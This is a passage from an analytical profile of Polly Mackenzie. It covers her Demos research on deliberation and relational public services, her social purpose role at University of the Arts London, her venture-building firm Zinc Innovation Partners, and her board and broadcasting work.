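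The polling on low pay also found agreement across party lines. 71 per cent of people said they would accept higher taxes and prices to give low-paid workers better pay and conditions, including 72 per cent of Labour voters and 70 per cent of Conservative voters. But in the Polis exercise, both groups opposed giving key workers more generous unemployment benefits than anyone else. Demos therefore recommended action on low pay generally, with a higher minimum wage and better sick pay, and advised against making a public sector pay rise the core of a post-Covid settlement.

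The agreement between parties is the strongest of these results, because the question included a cost and the sample was representative. The evidence that opinion had changed is weaker. Demos reported that 68 per cent of people thought low-paid workers had been very important during the pandemic, while 40 per cent said they had thought so before it. But the 40 per cent relies on people's memories of their earlier opinions, which may be inaccurate after months of clapping for nurses. Demos also compared its 71 per cent with a 2019 poll in which 64 per cent wanted all public sector workers to receive a living wage, but that was a different question about a different group.

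Renew Normal was also not the kind of deliberation Mackenzie had recommended, because most participants filled in a survey or voted on statements by themselves. Polis can find a compromise that people already accept, but it cannot help them reach a new one, which the hardest decisions usually require. Demos seems to have recognised this, since it recommended a consensus-building process, such as a citizens' assembly, for trade policy. It also conceded that many people see democracy as a contest of ideas in which one side wins, and that some activists equate consensus with surrender. It answered that a country could not recover from so large a shock without acting together.

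### Four essays on democracy

Mackenzie set out the theory behind this work in *Making Democracy Work*, a series of four essays for Demos.

In the opening essay, Demos' *Making democracy work*, she argues that a well-designed democracy not only chooses governments but also gives the state legitimacy and builds trust between citizens, and that people who trust one another are more willing to help strangers. In *Living in the Exponential Age*, she describes a dozen trends that are splitting society into isolated individuals and opposing tribes. The series covers technology because it is changing how people interact and how markets work. She argues that as the interests of different groups diverge, it becomes harder to make policy by consent.

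This is a deeper problem than the one she described to Simms, because honest campaigns could fix false promises, but even an honest government will disappoint many people if groups want different things. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Renew Normal, which found Labour and Conservative voters two points apart on low pay. Both could be true if people agree on aims but disagree about who should pay or whom they trust. In that case, a list of shared aims won't resolve much of the disagreement.

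*The humble policy maker* turns to the people who make policy. Mackenzie criticises partisan thinking and technocracy (leaving decisions to experts), both of which she had practised in government, and explains how she changed her mind. The last essay, *The Gravitational State*, gives her alternative. She argues that society "doesn't happen by accident", so the state should take a leading role in pulling people together and solve problems in ways that leave citizens better able to handle the next one. She called this collaborative democracy. Demos kept using the idea after she left for University of the Arts London in 2022, and Levin, Curtis and colleagues (2024) present their work in *Citizens' White Paper* as part of it.

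A liberal might well be uneasy about a state that sets out to shape society, because a government that decides how citizens should relate to one another has a great deal of power. Mackenzie herself had helped Clegg produce a pamphlet in 2009 in favour of taking power away from the centre. Her best answer to this concern, in a separate paper on public services, is for the state to pay for the meeting place and let local people decide what to do in it.

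### The Social State

In *The Social State*, Mackenzie (2021) began with the Centre for Mental Health's forecast that 10 million people would need support because of the pandemic, about three times as many as services could treat. The NHS had taken more than a decade to build a talking therapy programme that received 1.6 million referrals a year. She concluded that no realistic amount of money would let the state meet this need by doing more of the same.

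She blamed "inputism", the habit of judging a government by how much it does rather than by the difference it makes. Her example was the Conservatives' 2019 election offer of more nurses, hospitals, police and prison cells. In the usual metaphor for prevention, governments spend so much on ambulances at the bottom of a cliff that they cannot afford a fence at the top. Mackenzie thought the reality was worse, because governments count each ambulance journey as a success and have no good way to measure the value of a fence.

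She proposed instead to build public services around relationships. Patients with long-term conditions might see the same GP each time. Services would work with volunteers and neighbours and introduce their users to one another, for instance through job clubs that unemployed people had a right to join. Web forms and chatbots could handle standardised tasks, leaving staff more time for people. In a Demos poll of 1,000 adults in May 2021, 71 per cent wanted to be able to get to know the people who provide their local services, and 64 per cent said the same of the other people who use them.

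Her main evidence was Healthier Fleetwood, a community health scheme in one of the most deprived parts of the country, with groups for activities such as gardening and singing. Attendance at accident and emergency departments fell by 20 per cent in Fleetwood while it rose by nearly 5 per cent in surrounding areas. The comparison is encouraging, but results from one town cannot show whether the scheme caused the fall or would work elsewhere. Mackenzie acknowledged that national policymakers doubted whether anyone could copy such projects, and proposed shared data and technology to make copying them easier. Capita, a large outsourcing company that supported the paper, had an obvious interest in that kind of work, though Mackenzie also wanted national government to pass power to councils, and councils to pass it to community groups.

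Here Mackenzie did answer the doubt about who takes part. Leaving services to communities could help the places that need it least, because richer areas have more people with the time and contacts to run things. In a Demos poll from August 2020, 61 per cent of people in the highest social grade knew their neighbours' names and contact details, compared with 36 per cent in one of the lowest. Mackenzie agreed that a hands-off approach would be unjust, but rejected national control as the solution. She argued that it makes services too uniform and takes power from the people it is supposed to help, and that poorer areas still do worse under it. She wanted services to work through existing networks where these were strong, and to spend money on building them where they were weak.

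Her point about poorer areas is the weakest of these, because national standards may have kept the gap from growing even if they did not close it. The proposal to build networks where they are missing is better, but it depends on central government sending more money to poor areas and then letting local people decide how to spend it. Ministers would have to answer for spending they did not control, on results that she argues are hard to measure.

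## University leadership, venture building and public roles since 2022

Mackenzie joined University of the Arts London (UAL), an art and design university with 20,000 students and 5,000 staff, as Chief Social Purpose Officer in July 2022. UAL had announced her appointment on 14 March, quoting her hope that it would lead a global movement "to structure our anchor institutions around social purpose" (UAL, 2022). Anchor institutions are large local organisations, such as universities and hospitals, that are unlikely to move away, so their hiring and buying matter a great deal to the area. UAL also described her as founding chief executive of the Women's Equality Party, while another account gives her title as "founding director".

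### What the job involved

Her UKRI biography lists her duties as environmental and social governance, civic engagement, communications and development. Environmental and social governance covers matters such as a university's emissions, its suppliers and how it treats staff. Civic engagement is a university's work with local people and organisations, and "development" at universities usually means fundraising.

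These duties came together in a new Social Purpose Group. *Nigel Ball appointed Director of Social Purpose Lab* (Austin, 2023) lists its parts as the fundraising team, the communications and brand directorate, a Storytelling Institute and the Social Purpose Lab. The Lab had to define a measurable framework for the university's decisions and then get academic and operational managers to follow it. It also housed a small policy team to develop proposals for the education and creative sectors. Ball, the Lab's director, reported to Mackenzie and had previously run a research centre at Oxford on partnerships between government and other sectors. He arrived in May 2023, ten months after she did.

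With funding from the AKO Foundation, the AKO Storytelling Institute paired artists with campaigners. According to FE News' *University of the Arts London launches new AKO Storytelling Institute*, its first programme included films about climate change, a scheme with Citizens UK to match artists with grassroots groups, and a project on creativity and care with the Greater London Authority. Mackenzie said that stories could change the minds of people "who never thought they would bend", and that she wanted the institute to become a leading source of evidence on what works. Good evidence of that kind is hard to get because people choose which films to watch, so viewers who are worried about the climate after a documentary may well have been worried before they saw it.

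Both announcements describe plans, so they show what she set up but not how well it worked. When James Purnell, the vice-chancellor who had appointed her, resigned in June 2024, he said UAL had "led the sector on social purpose" (The Art Newspaper, 2024), but he was praising his own term of office and gave no figures.

Mackenzie stayed on after him and was still in the post in September 2024, when she discussed climate change and the arts on a podcast about corporate purpose (Anthesis, *Can the Creative Arts Slow Down Climate Change?*, 2024). Her biographies give 2025 as the year she left, but no month or reason. Zinc, the investment firm she now works with, puts her time at UAL at three years, so she probably left around the summer.

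### Her case for the post

Zinc also calls her the first chief social purpose officer in higher education. A few months into the job, Mackenzie argued in Research Professional News that every university should have one.

She began with universities' reputation. Newspapers, she wrote, present them as a left-wing conspiracy to make young people "woke, smug, indebted and unemployed", and university leaders have been too cowed to answer. She thought leaders could answer properly only if they knew what good their universities did. The British Standards Institution had just published guidance for "purpose-driven organisations", in which it asked each organisation to identify its own contribution to the long-term wellbeing of people and the planet. Mackenzie wanted universities to write this down as a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how an organisation's work leads to the results it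 hopes for. Managers could then look for the steps where this breaks down.

For UAL, she suggested that creative work improves people's wellbeing directly and helps new ideas catch on. It also supports the economy, of which the creative industries make up about 6 per cent. But she thought a university had to do as much good as it could, not just show that it did some. That meant asking whether it was teaching the wrong people, shutting out its neighbours or leaving graduates without decent work.

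She distinguished all this from existing schemes, such as the civic university movement, in which universities commit to buying and training locally. A university can join one of these without changing its teaching, but she thought a purpose-led university had to change it. Her example was fashion, an industry with serious problems of waste, emissions and exploitation, for which UAL trains designers. The university was rewriting its courses so that all students would learn sustainable and ethical practice. She recognised that this would not be enough, because new graduates have little say over how a clothing company makes its clothes, so she also wanted UAL to press the industry to change.

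The fashion example is persuasive because it identifies something a university would do differently. Her argument for the post itself is weaker. If purpose belongs at the centre of everything, giving it to one executive risks turning it into the "side hustle" she warns against, which other managers can leave to her department. She could reply that a university still needs a finance director even though everyone in it has to care about money. Her article doesn't address this, and ends by saying that the purpose matters more than the job.

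Mackenzie was responsible for measuring UAL's social value while also running its publicity and fundraising, both of which benefit from a flattering answer. An outside evaluator would have been better placed to report that a popular course did little good. Mackenzie said that universities should listen to their critics. She also acknowledged that UAL might not be making the world better, but she treated this as a remote possibility, and wrote that once universities could quantify their value they could "start to shout about it".

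When she was appointed, Mackenzie said she wanted to "embed social, racial and climate justice for all". Academics might also object that researchers disagree about what justice requires in each of these areas, and that a university that adopts official aims may make it harder for its staff to argue against them. UAL planned both to cut its emissions and to campaign on contested policy, and the risk is greater with campaigning.

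### Zinc Innovation Partners

Mackenzie is now co-founder and chief executive of Zinc Innovation Partners, which helps researchers turn their work into businesses. It grew out of Zinc, which started in 2017 with the London School of Economics as a founding partner. Zinc's founders include Paul Kirby, a former head of the Number 10 Policy Unit, and Saul Klein, a technology investor.

Zinc is a venture builder, which means it starts with people and a problem and helps them form a company, whereas an ordinary venture capital fund chooses between existing companies. By February 2023, Zinc had helped more than 200 entrepreneurs start over 60 businesses, according to LSE's *Join the next generation of founders working on solutions for financial security* (2023).

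Mackenzie's firm sells help with most stages of turning a promising scientific result into a company that people can invest in. Someone must first work out what the university owns and whether a patent could protect it. The scientist then has to find out who would pay for a product, which often changes the product, and recruit people who can run a business, since many academics want to stay in academia. The university usually licenses the invention to the new company, known as a spinout, often in return for shares. Zinc Innovation Partners' *We can help you innovate* lists searches for usable intellectual property, training and coaching for teams, and fellowships that place postdoctoral researchers in young companies.

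Prominent funders include public bodies such as UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's main research funder, and charities such as Wellcome, which funds health research. The largest programme for which the firm gives a budget is the Healthy Ageing Catalyst, run with UKRI. It has supported 73 research teams from 43 universities with £7.4m, or roughly £100,000 a team, to work on ways for older people to stay well and independent. A second programme, on food, brought together more than 100 researchers from 73 organisations. They formed 41 teams, ten of which were selected for money and further help.

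These figures mostly count people reached and money spent. Mackenzie had criticised governments in *The Social State* for judging themselves by such measures, and her criticism applies here too, because the figures do not show how many teams formed a company that lasted or sold anything useful to an older person. Medical products can take many years to reach patients, which is a reasonable excuse, but the firm could still report how many of the 73 teams had found a customer or an investor.

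Mackenzie should not get all the credit for it either. The firm's website has a 2025 copyright date, so the firm probably began that year, but Zinc had launched its Innovation Fellowships in September 2023, when Mackenzie was still at UAL. Rachel Carey, her co-founder and the firm's chief scientist, had been at Zinc since 2017.

Some of the firm's work is close to Mackenzie's earlier interests. With Wellcome, it connected more than 600 people and organisations working on digital treatments for anxiety, depression and psychosis. It also belongs to RADIANT, a network of universities and health bodies that helps developers of digital health products and AI get through regulation. The firm wants regulators to learn from these developers so that the rules encourage growth. Developers know where rules are unclear or out of date, but they also profit from faster approval while patients carry much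 of the risk. Regulators therefore need to hear from patients as well, an approach Mackenzie recommended for public services when she ran Demos.

### Research England and other boards

Mackenzie sits on the council of Research England, the part of UKRI that funds English universities. It spends more than £2.5bn a year, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Dr Sharon Ellis appointed as Council Member for Research England*. Much of this is block grants, which universities can divide as they see fit, whereas the research councils pay for particular projects. Research England also oversees the Research Excellence Framework, the periodic grading of universities' research that helps decide how much each one gets.

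The council advises the executive chair, who makes the decisions. UKRI's *Appointment of Council Members* (2025) asks members to act as a "critical friend" to the chair on matters such as the balance of funding and the risks of large investments. They normally serve for up to three years, and UKRI pays £6,850 a year for an expected 20 days' work. In May 2025 it was looking for three new members and wanted "socio-political expertise", among other things. Mackenzie may have joined in that round, and she was a member by April 2026.

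Mackenzie advises one part of UKRI, and her work at her firm also depends on UKRI because the firm runs programmes with it. The connection is public, as her UKRI biography names the firm, and the rules for public office require members to declare and resolve such interests. This overlap would matter most if the council discussed how much Research England should spend on commercialising research.

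She has three smaller roles. She sits on the advisory council of the Future Governance Forum, a think tank, and is a non-executive director of Door 10, a recruitment company. She also chairs the policy committee of Family Business UK, a trade association for family-owned firms. A trade association exists to promote its members' interests, whereas at Demos she had to find positions that people from several parties could accept.

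### How To Win An Election

Mackenzie has also become a regular political commentator. She is a panellist on *How To Win An Election*, a weekly podcast from The Times in which former party strategists discuss current politics. It began before the 2024 general election, when the journalist Matt Chorley presented it and the other panellists were Peter Mandelson from Labour and the Conservative Daniel Finkelstein. Hugo Rifkind now presents, and Sally Morgan, a former aide to Tony Blair, speaks from the Labour side. The Times mentions Mackenzie in its summary of the latest episode, from early December 2026, about the row over Labour's education reforms.

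Several episodes that autumn touched on her own past. The dates are from moon.fm's *How To Take Back Control Of Slogans* (2026) page. On 24 September she and her colleagues discussed a YouGov projection of a hung parliament and how hard it would be to form a coalition, a subject she had more experience of than anyone else in the conversation. On 15 October the panel discussed a failed attempt to remove Ed Davey, her first employer in politics, as Liberal Democrat leader. In November she told a story about a "grey-faced spook" who had accused her of leaking government secrets. On 28 September the panel discussed how listeners could tell whether AI had been used in political speeches, but the episode summary does not include her view.

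### Small ideas

In October 2026 Mackenzie returned to consulting the public, again with Martin Lewis, on BBC Radio 5 Live's *The Money-Festo*. It covered tax relief on commuting, holidays in term time and shrinking products such as chocolate bars. Lewis had tried out the format on his radio podcast in 2024, when listeners proposed changes to consumer law and Mackenzie, as the "Polly-filter", judged whether they would work.

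The new version, the Small Ideas Initiative, is much larger. Lake (2026), in *Martin Lewis funds charity-run “Small Ideas Initiative”*, reports that Lewis gave £175,000 to two charities, Involve and Nesta's Centre for Collective Intelligence, to collect cheap and practical fixes for everyday annoyances. The public had until 12 November to submit ideas. The charities will narrow these to about 200 and develop them into policy proposals, and Lewis plans to consult the public again on the proposals. A panel will then choose around 50 and try to get them adopted. Mackenzie helped Lewis develop the scheme and sits on the panel, whose members include politicians from Reform UK, the Conservatives, Labour, the SNP and the Greens. She told the Guardian that it was meant to rebuild confidence that government can sort things out, whichever party has the ideas.

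An idea qualifies only if about 80 per cent of people would agree with it, whatever their politics. Lewis's examples are live sewage updates for beaches and a standard format for allergen menus. At Demos, Mackenzie argued for deliberation mainly because she wanted the public to face hard trade-offs, but here the organisers screen them out. The rule does suit her present aim, because someone who has given up on government is more likely to notice a nuisance being fixed than a well-argued report on social care.

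If nobody has made a small change that is cheap and popular, it probably has an opponent, such as a restaurant owner who would have to reprint the menus or a water company that would rather not publicise its spills. The panel cannot overrule these opponents, so it has to persuade ministers, councils and regulators. People who sent in ideas will be able to count how many of the 50 are adopted.
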